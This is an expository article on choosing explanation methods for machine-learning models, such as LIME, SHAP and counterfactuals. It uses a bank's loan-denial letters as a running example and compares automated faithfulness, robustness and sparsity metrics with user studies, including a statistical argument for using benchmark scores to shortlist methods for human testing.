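# Using automated benchmarks to choose explanation methods or to shortlist them for user studies

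## Explanation methods and the ways of evaluating them

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning that tries to account for what models do. Its basic tool is the explanation method, a procedure that produces an account of why a model gave an output. Researchers have published hundreds of these methods over the past decade, far more than anyone could compare in experiments with human participants, so they do much of their comparing with automated benchmarks, which score explanations by computation, without human readers. A benchmark can rank many methods quickly and cheaply, but it is much less clear whether the top-ranked method would help a person most.

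### One refused loan, several kinds of explanation

Suppose a US bank uses a machine-learning model to decide on loans. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires it to give rejected applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision, in a letter called an adverse action notice. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) interprets this to mean that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and says that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The letter does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The bank must still choose a method for identifying those factors, and its data team has proposed a dozen.

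Most of the dozen will probably be feature attributions, which give each input feature a number for its influence on the output. On images, software usually draws these numbers as a heat map, called a saliency map. According to *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024), US lenders typically score features with LIME or SHAP and put the highest-scoring features in the letter. LIME, presented in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), makes many altered copies of the applicant's record, runs the model on each, and gives more weight to the copies closest to the original. It then fits a linear model with only a few features to those results and uses its coefficients as the explanation. SHAP, presented in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), starts from the model's average prediction and adds the applicant's features one at a time,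 recording how far the prediction moves at each step. Because the size of a step can depend on the order, SHAP averages over all possible orders. The resulting numbers add up to the difference between the average prediction and the applicant's.

A counterfactual explanation shows a changed input for which the model would have given a different output. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have been offered it with an income of £45,000. One refusal usually has several counterfactuals, and they point out that the smallest change is not always the most helpful to report, since some features are hard or impossible for the applicant to alter.

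An example-based explanation points to other cases. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, imagine a bank telling a customer that her profile resembles those of other people it refused. A concept-based explanation uses higher-level ideas than single inputs. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) presents TCAV, a technique in which an analyst defines a concept by collecting examples of it, then tests whether the concept influences a neural network's decisions. The original experiments used image classifiers. To use TCAV, a bank would have to collect, for example, files that show unstable income.

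Different readers may need different kinds of explanation. *An Ontology-Enabled Approach For User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations of AI Systems* (2024) describes a credit-approval case in which data scientists get decision rules, loan officers get prototypical past customers, and applicants get the factors that would have changed the result.

Even for one reader, explanation methods can disagree about the same applicant. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a procedure that a US bank has proposed. It uses a relative of SHAP to divide the gap between the applicant's risk score and that of an approved reference profile among the factors that differ. In the paper's example, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 points to the risk score, but only when they occur together.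 Delinquency adds 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method averages over the orders in which the factors can be changed, so it assigns 2 points each to credit history and credit use. A denial letter with room for two reasons therefore lists delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting credit use alone would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either factor in the letter. If the credit use figure was a clerical error, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

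A method that looked for the single most effective change would choose one of the factors the letter leaves out. But when two factors are present and either is enough to trigger a penalty, changing only one doesn't remove the penalty, so a ranking by single changes would score both as having no effect.

### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts the tests the bank could use to compare the candidates into three levels. Most later work uses its terms.

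Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing the real task. For the bank, that means loan officers deciding on actual applications with the explanation in front of them, or applicants using the letter to try to improve their records. It takes the most time and effort of any level, since it occupies people who have jobs to do and needs careful experimental design, but it directly tests whether the system serves its purpose. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest comparing the results with a demanding baseline, which is how much a human-written explanation would have helped.

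Human-grounded evaluation uses lay people and a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. For example, online participants might see a loan applicant's profile with an explanation and guess what the model decided. Lay participants are easier to find and cheaper than loan officers, and the experimenter can control conditions such as time pressure. Such a study can show that people in general understand one kind of explanation better than another. Whether that explanation would also help loan officers make better decisions depends on how closely the simplified task resembles their job. Doshi-Velez and Kim list the design of such tasks as an open problem.

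Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. It measures a formal property of the explanation as a proxy for the human result. The score is called an automated metric. It might count the features in an explanation, or record how much the prediction changes when software deletes the features that the explanation ranks highest. Researchers most often try to measure faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the model's output. The evaluation mostly requires computing time, which can be short. Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction of a model made of 1,000 decision trees, so explaining the predictions for a thousand refused applicants would take less than an hour.

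Computation can show that an explanation has the property in question, but not, by itself, that the property helps anyone. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore consider this level of evaluation most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model or explanation being tested, though they also allow it when a method is immature or a human experiment would be unethical. In practice, researchers often skip the validation. Keane and colleagues found that developers of counterfactual methods mostly relied on intuition to claim that people would find their explanations plausible, then supported the claim with a metric based on the same intuition.

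*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) collects arguments for automated evaluation besides its lower cost. People tend to favour simple explanations that match their expectations, which can penalise a method that reflects the model more accurately. If the bank's model relies on a quirk of data entry, a faithful explanation will look absurd, and participants asked which explanation seems more sensible will prefer the one that hides the quirk. A user study therefore does not replace a faithfulness check. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) argues that faithfulness is necessary in most cases, but that a correct explanation can still be too coarse to be very informative.

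### What user studies measure

To test whether an explanation method helps people, researchers have to measure that help as a number. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann et al., 2022) reviewed 97 user studies and found many different measures. Five kinds of result matter most for comparing explanation methods.

Forward simulation accuracy is the share of cases in which a participant correctly predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is right. In a related task, counterfactual simulation, participants identify what would have to change for the model to give a different answer. Both test understanding of the model. Finance is the most common setting for such studies.

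Decision accuracy is the share of cases in which a person working with the model reaches the correct decision. Correctness here depends on the actual outcome, such as whether a borrower repaid. A loan officer could therefore become excellent at forward simulation, predicting even the model's mistakes, and still approve the wrong loans. Researchers usually hope that the person and the model together will be more accurate than either alone.

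Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Rong and colleagues call agreeing with wrong outputs overtrust and rejecting correct ones undertrust. Decision accuracy can hide both. Suppose the model is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no applications. An officer who always agrees with it gets 80 right. So does an officer who catches all 20 errors but overrules 20 correct decisions, and the two need very different help from an explanation.

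Time is how long the task takes, or how long a participant needs to read the explanation. A quicker decision is an improvement only if accuracy doesn't fall.

Self-reported ratings are what participants say about their own trust, satisfaction or understanding. They are easy to collect, but it is also easy to read too much into them. In a lending study in *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024), participants imagined that they were loan applicants and rated how actionable three types of explanation were. The ratings measured how useful the advice seemed to them, but not whether following it would help anyone get a loan. Rong and colleagues report that perceived and actual understanding often differ. Explanations tend to make people feel that they understand the model better, but results on tasks that test their understanding are mixed. *Features of Explainability* (2022)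 warns that users can even grow more confident in an app's advice without learning anything about how the app works.

For any of these measures, human usefulness is the gain an explanation brings on a stated task compared with having no explanation. A study therefore needs a control group as well as a group for each method. Each group is called an arm, and a study can include only a limited number of them.

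### Why there are always too many candidates

The bank has more than a dozen options, because each method comes in several versions. A LIME user has to choose how many altered copies to make, how to measure their distance from the original, how quickly a copy's weight falls with that distance (the kernel width), and how many features to report. Lundberg and Lee describe several ways to approximate SHAP values, some of which assume that features are independent or that the model is linear.

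Different comparison points produce more versions of an explanation method. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that needs an approved reference profile. Its developers illustrated it with a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile on each predictor. Shanklin and colleagues argue instead for a profile close to the approval threshold, since the letter should tell applicants where they fell short of qualifying. The choice of profile can change the letter's content. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026), the leading factor behind a poor score changes with the credit profiles used for comparison.

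The bank also has to decide how to display the reasons. It can list two or four, as a sentence or a bar chart, with or without numbers. These details matter. Keane and colleagues describe a series of experiments in which people rated counterfactuals that changed two or three features well above those that changed only one, although many developers had assumed that fewer changes were better.

Combining three kernel widths, three sample sizes, four explanation lengths and three layouts gives 108 versions of LIME alone. One of the largest studies in the review by Rong and colleagues had 1,250 participants for five conditions, or 250 per condition. At that rate, testing the LIME versions would take 27,000 people. Showing every version to every participant would require fewer people, but 108 is too many for one person to sit through, and studies with experts often have only five or ten participants.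 Many of the versions would look nearly identical to a reader, but someone would still have to find out which ones.

Practitioners run into the same problem. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods and found that they used 16 feature-attribution techniques. About half had picked their method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and nine complained that parameter choices were unclear.

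### How often anyone tests a method on people

Few papers that introduce an explanation method test it with users. Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 such papers, published at twelve major conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third offered only anecdotal evidence, such as a few convincing examples. A quantitative evaluation appeared in 58% of the papers, and a user study in 22%. Fewer than a quarter of those user studies involved domain experts, so roughly one paper in twenty had evidence from the kind of person who might use the method.

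User studies are also rare in more recent papers. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these papers, 77% proposed a new method, 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness, and 11% included a user study. These percentages are approximate, since the classifier agreed with human readers on 88% of a small sample of answers. The difference between this 11% and the 22% reported by Nauta and colleagues is not evidence of a decline, because the two reviews cover different conferences and Nauta and colleagues counted only papers that introduced a method.

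The most quoted figure for the share of explainability papers that report a study with people is also the least reliable. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 explainability papers in a database search. Only 253 had phrases such as "user interview" or "human evaluation" in the title or abstract, and 128 of those reported a study with people, which is 0.7% of the total. The search missed any paper that described its study in other terms, so the true share is surely higher. Suh and colleagues note that even a tenfold error would raise it only to 7%.

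Keane and colleagues reviewed 100 papers on counterfactual methods. Twenty-five tested their own method on people, usually against no explanation, and only seven compared it with another method. A bank that wants to know which of two counterfactual methods works better for applicants will therefore seldom find a study that compares them.

The reason is mostly the time that user studies take. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for language models, observes that researchers rarely run evaluations on real tasks because they take so long, and that even evaluations on simplified tasks are slow. Companies have the same incentives. Of the 34 people Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, only four had run a user study, while twelve had used quantitative metrics.

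### Two decisions

So the bank will probably turn to automated scores. It could put the best-scoring method's output straight into the letters, in which case refused applicants would be the first people to find out whether it helps. Or it could use the scores to shortlist three or four methods for a user study, then choose between them based on the results. A weak method on the shortlist would waste part of the study, but participants would never see a good method that had been eliminated because of its scores.

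## How choosing one method differs from drawing up a shortlist

If the bank uses the top-scoring explanation method in its letters without a user study, the automated score has to be right about that one method. A much less accurate score can be good enough for drawing up a shortlist. With four places on the shortlist, the most helpful method reaches the user study if it ranks in the top four.

Including a bad method on the shortlist wastes an arm of the user study, but the results will reveal the mistake. Dropping a good method is worse because the team will probably never find out, since an untested method produces no results that could contradict its benchmark score. Someone choosing a single method doesn't have to weigh these two mistakes against each other, because picking a worse method means passing over a better one, and the applicants bear the consequences.

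A shortlist should lean towards keeping doubtful candidates. How far depends on the cost of testing a candidate compared with the cost of missing a good one. *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* combines both costs in one formula for Eve, an automated drug-screening system. The value of selective screening is the money saved on compounds that Eve doesn't test, minus the cost of any hits it misses and the cost of running the selection. The bank could do the same calculation with study arms in place of compounds. Missing a good candidate would cost the bank something only if the ones it kept were worse. If three candidates are equally good, dropping two of them does no harm.

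### Ten candidates and one imperfect score

A small statistical model shows how much the two uses of a score differ. Each candidate method has a proxy score and a human usefulness. Both are standardised, so 0 is the average candidate and 1 is one standard deviation better than average. Both follow a normal distribution, and their correlation is r. That gives

usefulness = r × score + √(1 − r²) × noise,

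where the noise is a standard normal draw unrelated to the score. Among methods with a given score, the average usefulness is therefore r times that score.

The largest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54. With ten candidates, the top scorer's usefulness therefore averages r × 1.54, where r is the correlation between benchmark score and usefulness. That is 0.46 for a weak proxy (r = 0.3) and 1.08 for a strong one (r = 0.7).

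Suppose we use the proxy to shortlist four of the ten methods, test those four on people, and keep the winner. We assume for now that the human test measures usefulness without error. The four highest of ten proxy scores have expected values of 1.54, 1.00, 0.66 and 0.38, which average 0.89. At r = 0.3, the average usefulness of the four is 0.3 × 0.89 = 0.27, hardly better than that of the whole pool. But usefulness still varies widely among the four, with a standard deviation of about 0.97, because the proxy accounts for only 9% of the variance in usefulness. The best of four normal draws is on average 1.03 standard deviations above their mean, so the winner's expected usefulness is 0.27 + 0.97 × 1.03, or 1.27.

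At r = 0.7, the shortlisted methods have a higher average usefulness, 0.63, and vary less, with a standard deviation of 0.82. The expected usefulness of the final pick is 1.48, including about 0.01 for a slight skew in the shortlisted methods' usefulness. The table gives the final pick's expected usefulness for several shortlist sizes.

| Methods kept | Kept at random | Kept by a proxy with r = 0.3 | Kept by a proxy with r = 0.7 |
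|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no human test) | 0 | 0.46 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 1.34 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.27 | 1.48 |
| 10 (all) | 1.54 | 1.54 | 1.54 |

Suppose usefulness means the gain in loan officers' accuracy at predicting the model's output, and its standard deviation across the ten methods is 4 percentage points. The method ranked first by the weak proxy would then beat the average candidate by about 2 points, and the best method on its shortlist of four would beat it by about 5.

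Most of that difference comes from the human test. Testing four randomly chosen methods on people would yield 1.03, so using the weak proxy to pick the four adds only 0.24. That gain is modest, but worth having if the scores cost almost nothing. The weak proxy is poor at choosing a single method, and even the strong proxy, used without a human test, barely beats testing four random methods on people. A proxy used alone would need a correlation of about 0.82 to match the result of testing the weak proxy's shortlist of four.

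Averages don't show all of the risk. At r = 0.3, the top scorer is actually the best of the ten methods only about 20% of the time, and it is worse than the average candidate about 32% of the time. A shortlist of four includes the best method about 59% of the time and has no above-average method only about 2% of the time. At r = 0.7, the top scorer is the best method about 42% of the time, and the shortlist includes the best method about 86% of the time.

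In the model, each additional arm adds less usefulness than the one before. With the weak proxy, going from one method to two adds 0.46, a third adds 0.21, a fourth 0.13 and a fifth 0.09. In the loan officers' units, the fifth arm adds about a third of a percentage point. A bank that knows what an arm costs can use these figures to decide how many methods to test. It will also need a control arm with no explanation, because a usefulness of 1.27 means only that a method beats the average candidate, which may be worthless.

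### When a proxy keeps two methods in order

The correlation describes a whole pool of methods. For a single pair, *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) gives a condition under which a proxy ranks the two methods in the same order as human results would. The paper states this condition for language models that stand in for study participants, but the algebra holds for any proxy on the same scale as the human result.

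Write each method's proxy value as its human result plus an error. Subtract one method's value from the other's:

proxy gap = human gap + difference between the errors.

If method A helps people more than method B, the human gap is positive. The proxy gap is then also positive whenever the difference between the errors is smaller in size than the human gap. A larger difference still leaves the proxy gap positive if it favours A, because it adds to the gap.

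Suppose that, in a user study, method A would raise accuracy by 12 points, B by 8 and C by 7. A proxy with errors of −1, −2 and +1 gives them 11, 6 and 8. C wrongly ranks above B because their errors differ by 3 points and their human results by only 1. A still ranks above C because their errors differ by only 2 points and their human results by 5. Adding 10 to every error changes the proxy values to 21, 16 and 18. These estimates are far too high, but the order is the same because the shared error cancels when one method's value is subtracted from another's.

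Kenny and colleagues note that rankings become fragile when the human averages are close together or the explanation types overlap. In the correlation model, a proxy with r = 0.3 ranks a random pair of methods correctly 60% of the time, and one with r = 0.7 does so 75% of the time. If the two methods are only 0.2 standard deviations apart in usefulness, those figures fall to 52% and 56%, barely better than chance. At 2 standard deviations apart, they rise to 67% and 92%.

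Swapping two close methods also does little harm, since the loss is at most the small gap between them. The bank should worry about the weak proxy's 67%, which means that one time in three it would rank a clearly inferior method above a clearly superior one.

An error leaves the ranking intact only if all the candidates share it. If a metric overrates every feature attribution by 3 points but scores counterfactual explanations correctly, the attributions will stay in the right order relative to each other but may displace a better counterfactual method from the shortlist. Similarly, a proxy that overrates every explanation by 10 points, but not the no-explanation control, can rank the explanations perfectly and still make useless ones look helpful.

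### Where the reasoning comes from

Employers faced this problem long before explainable AI existed. Trying out every applicant was too expensive, so they used a cheap test to predict who would do the job well. In 1939 Taylor and Russell published tables showing what share of the people hired would succeed, given the share of all applicants who could do the job, the share hired, and the correlation between test scores and job performance (the test's validity). *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension*, a guide to software that calculates such figures, gives an example in which half the applicants would succeed, the employer hires the top fifth, and the validity is 0.35. About 70% of those hired succeed, compared with 50% under random hiring.

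By the same calculation, an employer using the test turns away 72% of the applicants who would have succeeded. If the employer kept the top 40% instead, the success rate among those kept would fall to 64%, but the share of good applicants kept would rise from 28% to 51%. The success rate matters more for a final choice, since an employer that has filled all its vacancies may not care about the good applicants it missed. For a shortlist, the share of good applicants kept matters more.

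Adding a second test worsens the conflict. In another of the guide's examples, applicants must score in the top half on each of two tests, which have validities of 0.40 and 0.35 and a correlation of 0.30 between them. Only 30% pass both. Again, about 70% of those who pass would succeed, but the tests reject 58% of the good applicants. A bank that requires methods to reach a pass mark on every metric it can compute will lose good methods in the same way.

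The statistical guarantees for the two decisions also differ. *Selecting the Best One of Several Binomial Populations* (1957) gives the sample sizes needed to pick the best of several processes with a chosen probability. This guarantee holds only when the best process beats the second best by at least a margin that the experimenter sets beforehand. Eckman, Plumlee and Nelson (2020), in *Revisiting Subset Selection*, study procedures that need no such margin. These return a set of simulated alternatives that contains the best one with a guaranteed probability of, say, 95%. In a classic version from 1965, the set includes every alternative whose average comes within a calculated distance of the highest average, so it grows when several are nearly tied. Returning every alternative would also satisfy the guarantee, so a useful procedure should also keep the set as small as possible.

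Applying such a procedure to metric scores doesn't give the same protection for the human result. The distance in the 1965 rule allows for sampling noise and shrinks as the number of simulation runs grows. With enough runs, the bank could be almost certain that its shortlist contained the method with the highest true metric score. But more runs don't shrink the validity gap, so the bank would know no more than before about whether that method helps applicants.

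The theory of selection through an associated characteristic fits this problem more closely. In *Selection using a dichotomized auxiliary variate*, Rogers (1985) studies the use of an easier, related measurement to choose among objects whose value is hard to observe. He compares two rules. One keeps a fixed number of objects with the highest measurements, and Yeo and David (1984) had already calculated the probability that this set includes the k best. The other keeps every object above a fixed mark, so the size of the set varies. If a user study has room for only four methods, the bank must use the first rule. Rogers also finds that the chance of including all of the k best goes to zero as the pool grows, if k grows in proportion to it. This matters less for a shortlist, which needs to include only one of them.

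Drug developers have used a model nearly identical to the one above. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) represent each drug candidate by a laboratory measurement and a later outcome, with a given correlation between the two. They then calculate what share of the candidates chosen by the measurement succeed. Across much of the range they examined, raising the correlation by 0.1 helped more than screening ten times as many candidates. When the correlation was very low, screening more candidates barely helped.

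A bank that can generate 108 versions of LIME in an afternoon may still gain slightly more from a better metric than from extra candidates. In the ten-candidate model, the candidate that the weak proxy ranks first has an expected usefulness of 0.46. This would rise to 0.75 with a hundred candidates, and to 0.77 with the original ten and a metric with a correlation of 0.5. Scannell and Bosley also show that adding a second measurement can lower the success rate when it largely repeats the first and has little correlation with the outcome, so agreement between two metrics does not in itself make them a better proxy than one.

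### How far the assumptions hold

Usefulness may not be normally distributed. One method may work while the other nine are equally mediocre. If the proxy still has a correlation of 0.3 with usefulness, the top scorer is the good method about 36% of the time, and a shortlist of four includes it about 76% of the time. Four methods picked at random would include it 40% of the time. These chances are better than in the normal case, but the comparison between choosing one method and drawing up a shortlist comes out the same way. Scannell and Bosley reran their drug model with other distributions and got results that were often similar and sometimes predictably different.

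A single correlation can also fail to show where on the scale the proxy is informative. Suppose a metric always ranks the five worst of ten methods at the bottom and orders the other five at random. Choosing its top scorer gives an expected usefulness of 0.74. Testing its top four with users and choosing the best gives 1.43, close to the 1.54 from testing all ten. Such a metric is nearly ideal for drawing up a shortlist but mediocre for choosing a single method. Some metrics may well be like this, since a broken explanation is probably easier to detect automatically than an excellent one.

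The expected maximum of 1.54 assumes ten independent candidates. Many of the LIME versions would be near-copies, which get similar scores and so tend to enter the shortlist together. In the extreme case, the ten candidates are five pairs of identical methods. The four highest scores then belong to two pairs, so the study compares only two different methods, and at r = 0.3 the winner's expected usefulness is 0.80. If the bank removes the duplicates first and then shortlists four of the five distinct methods, the winner's expected usefulness rises to 1.10 with the same number of study arms.

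A metric's correlation with usefulness may vary by task. For example, a metric might predict forward simulation well but not predict appropriate reliance at all. Suppose the correlation is 0.7 on one task and −0.1 on another. The average, 0.3, describes neither task. On the second task, the top scorer would be slightly worse than a random pick, at −0.15. A shortlist of four would still yield 0.94, because testing the four with people corrects most of the metric's error. When nobody has measured the correlation for the task at hand, this is probably the best reason to prefer a shortlist.

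Testing all ten methods looks best in the table because the table treats the human result as exact. Real studies are noisy, so testing only a shortlist can improve the final choice as well as save money. In *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023) analyse an algorithm that passes k of n items to a person, who picks one. The algorithm and the person each have an imperfect ranking of the items, and a ranking is less likely the more pairs it has in the wrong order. They prove that if the two are equally accurate and make their errors independently, a shortlist of two always leads to the best item being picked more often than either would pick it alone. With three items and moderate accuracy, each alone finds the best item 67% of the time, compared with 69% when the algorithm removes one item and the person chooses between the other two.

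The gain depends on that independence. Donahue and colleagues also consider a person who treats the algorithm's order as correct and only adds errors to it. The pair then always does worse than the algorithm alone, whatever the length of the list, and in the three-item case the 69% falls to 55%. Participants in a user study could be swayed similarly if they knew which explanation had scored highest. The same could happen to researchers if they used the scores to settle a near-tie in the human results. The bank should therefore hide the scores from the participants and set the rule for choosing a winner before the study begins.

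## Scoring explanation methods without people

Most automated scores come from a handful of calculations, and the example of one refused applicant can illustrate several of them. Suppose the bank's model gives her a risk score of 0.90, compared with 0.10 for an average applicant. A past delinquency adds 0.40, heavy credit use 0.25, recent credit inquiries 0.10 and a short time at her address 0.05. Explanation A reports these four amounts correctly. Explanation B swaps the amounts for delinquency and inquiries.

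### Faithfulness

One family of metrics removes features in order of attributed importance. Software replaces the applicant's values with average ones, starting with the feature that the explanation ranks highest. With explanation A, the risk score falls from 0.90 to 0.50, 0.25, 0.15 and finally 0.10. With B, it falls more slowly at first, to 0.80, 0.55, 0.15 and 0.10. Li, Du and colleagues, in *M4*, a benchmark for image and text models, average the drops:

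MoRF = (1 / (L + 1)) × Σ [f(x) − f(x_k)], for k from 0 to L,

where f is the model, L is the number of features and x_k is the input without its k highest-ranked features. (MoRF stands for "most relevant first".) Explanation A scores 0.52 and B scores 0.40. Removing the features in the opposite order gives the LeRF score ("least relevant first"), which should be low. It is 0.28 for A and 0.40 for B. Subtracting LeRF from MoRF gives the area between the two perturbation curves, or ABPC, which is 0.24 for A and 0 for B. A random order would also average 0 here, so by this measure B's ranking is worthless, although it has two of the four features right.

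Insertion metrics start from an average record and restore the applicant's own values, starting with the most important. The risk score averaged over these steps is 0.62 with A and 0.50 with B, and higher is better. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) defines sufficiency as the original score minus the score when only the top k features are kept. With k = 2, the score drops by 0.15 for A and 0.45 for B, so A's top two features account for much more of the decision.

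Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, point out that deletion and insertion scores depend only on how an explanation ranks the features. An explanation that gave delinquency 99% of the influence would score the same as A if it kept the same order. They also show that blacking out 40% of an image was enough to move an image classifier's internal representation far from those of normal test images. A score may therefore fall because the masked input is unusual rather than because the removed features were important.

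Another family checks whether the attributions can reproduce the model's output. Infidelity does this for small random changes to the input:

infidelity = average of [I·A − (f(x) − f(x − I))]²,

where I is the change and A holds the attributions per unit of each feature. Suppose I lowers credit use by 2 units and inquiries by 1, and the attributions are 0.05 and 0.03 per unit. They predict a drop of 0.13. If the model's score falls by only 0.10, the squared error is 0.0009.

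Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, rebuild the model's predictions on new data. For SHAP and LIME, they sort training records by a feature's value, average that feature's attributions within each of 20 bins, and join the averages into a curve. To predict the model's output for a new record, they read off one value from each feature's curve and add them up, along with a constant. The score is

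R² = 1 − Σ(f − g)² / Σ(f − f̄)²,

where g is the rebuilt prediction and f̄ is the model's average output. If the model gives three applicants 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and the rebuilt predictions are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, R² is 1 − 0.02/0.18, or 0.89. Always guessing the average would score 0.

On 13 real datasets, SHAP averaged 0.80 and LIME 0.54. Partial dependence and accumulated local effects, which plot a model's output against one feature at a time, scored 0.70 and 0.71. The procedure resembles forward simulation, except that a formula replaces the person. But because it only adds up single-feature effects, describing interactions can't raise an explanation's score. An example of an interaction is a short credit history that counts against an applicant only when combined with heavy credit use. Selbæk and Hammer also note that an explanation spread over forty features could score well and still be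 useless to a reader.

### Robustness, sparsity and known answers

Robustness metrics compare the explanations of similar inputs. A common version takes the largest change in the explanation per unit change in the input:

max over nearby x′ of ‖A(x) − A(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖,

where the double bars mean straight-line distance. Suppose one neighbour lies 0.1 away from the applicant and its attributions differ from hers by 0.03 on one feature and 0.04 on another. The explanation has moved by 0.05, a ratio of 0.5. If a second neighbour, 0.2 away, has an explanation that differs by 0.06, its ratio is only 0.3, so the score is 0.5. Lower is better.

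An explanation can get a perfect robustness score while containing no information. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) observes that a method that gives every feature the same weight is perfectly stable, whatever the model. The paper also describes a conflict between stability and faithfulness. If two features are interchangeable, retrained models will rely on one or the other about equally often, so any fixed ranking of the two will be wrong for about half of the models.

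Sparsity metrics measure how concentrated an explanation is. Gomez and colleagues rescale the attributions to run from 0 to 1 and divide 1 by their mean. Explanation A's amounts become 1, 0.57, 0.14 and 0, with a mean of 0.43, so its sparsity is 2.33. Explanation B has the same amounts in different places, so its sparsity is also 2.33. The calculation uses only the attributions, not the model, so it can't detect the error.

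For a real model, no true attribution exists to compare with, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out. Some benchmarks therefore build a task with a known answer. Li and colleagues painted patches onto images and reversed the labels of those images, so that a network had to use the patches to classify them correctly. A good saliency map should then highlight the patch. A simple score for the match is intersection over union:

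IoU = area in both regions / area in either region.

If a map highlights four squares, the true patch covers five, and three squares are in both, IoU is 3/6, or 0.5. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) instead uses measures from research on predicting where people look, including one that corrects for maps' tendency to favour the centre of an image.

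Li and colleagues used average precision, which is highest when a map ranks the patch's pixels above all others. Three established methods scored 0.998, 0.999 and 1.000, while random maps scored about 0.08. The test distinguished the established methods from random maps but not from each other.

### Scores for counterfactual explanations

Counterfactuals need different metrics, because they contain a changed record and no attributions. Three are basic:

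- Validity is the share of suggested changes that actually produce the wanted outcome. If 9 of 10 changed applications get approval, validity is 0.9.
- Proximity is the distance from the original record, Σ |x′_j − x_j| / s_j, where s_j is the typical spread of feature j. Smaller is better.
- Closeness to the data is the distance, measured in the same way, from the changed record to the nearest real one. Smaller is again better.

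For example, an applicant might earn £30,000 and use 80% of her available credit, with spreads of £10,000 for income and 20 percentage points for credit use. One counterfactual raises her income to £45,000, a distance of 1.5. Another raises it to £32,000 and cuts her credit use to 60%, a distance of 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2, so it is closer to her. But the nearest real applicant to the first counterfactual might earn £44,000 and use 80% of their credit, a distance of 0.1, while the nearest to the second might earn £38,000 and use 60%, a distance of 0.6. In that case, the first is more realistic because it is closer to the data.

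Many counterfactual methods minimise these same distances when they generate an explanation, so a good proximity score mostly shows that the optimiser worked. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) warn in *Unifying VXAI* that this makes the evaluation circular.

### The randomisation test

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests of whether an explanation depends on the model. In the parameter test, they replaced a trained image network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared each new saliency map with the original. In the label test, they trained a second network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with the original network's. If the maps barely change, the method can't be describing what the network learned.

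Plain gradients passed the randomisation test, as did GradCAM, which locates important regions using a network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation failed, and its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, was harder to judge. A bird's outline stayed visible in its maps after several rounds of randomisation. The rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero when Adebayo and colleagues kept the plus and minus signs, but stayed high when they took absolute values. Whether integrated gradients passes therefore depends on whether users will see the signs.

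Later benchmark authors treat the test as a filter. Li and colleagues describe it as an easy way to discard unfaithful methods, but say it can't rank the methods that pass because the result is only a yes or no. Dembinsky and colleagues group it with other tests that alter the model. Researchers can learn about a method in general from such tests, but Dembinsky and colleagues recommend metrics that leave the model unchanged for judging the quality of explanations in a particular deployment.

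The test is also easy to pass. A program that printed new random numbers for every applicant would pass, since its output would change whether or not the weights did. Failing is much more informative. If a method gave applicants the same reasons after the bank had shuffled its repayment records and retrained the model, the bank shouldn't put those reasons in a letter.

### What the benchmark suites run

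Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed 362 publications that each proposed a metric or a variant of one. They found more than 400 metrics and merged them into 41 groups. Eighteen groups directly target faithfulness, and only one targets the amount of computation required. The largest group, with 119 publications, compares explanations with a known or human-annotated answer. The next largest, with 75, removes or changes features in order of importance. Half of the groups have five publications or fewer, and eight have only one. Twenty-five groups apply to feature attributions, while the literature directly supports 15 for examples and counterfactuals and two for natural-language explanations. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest comparing a method with random or naive explanations, because few of the metrics come with a threshold for a good score.

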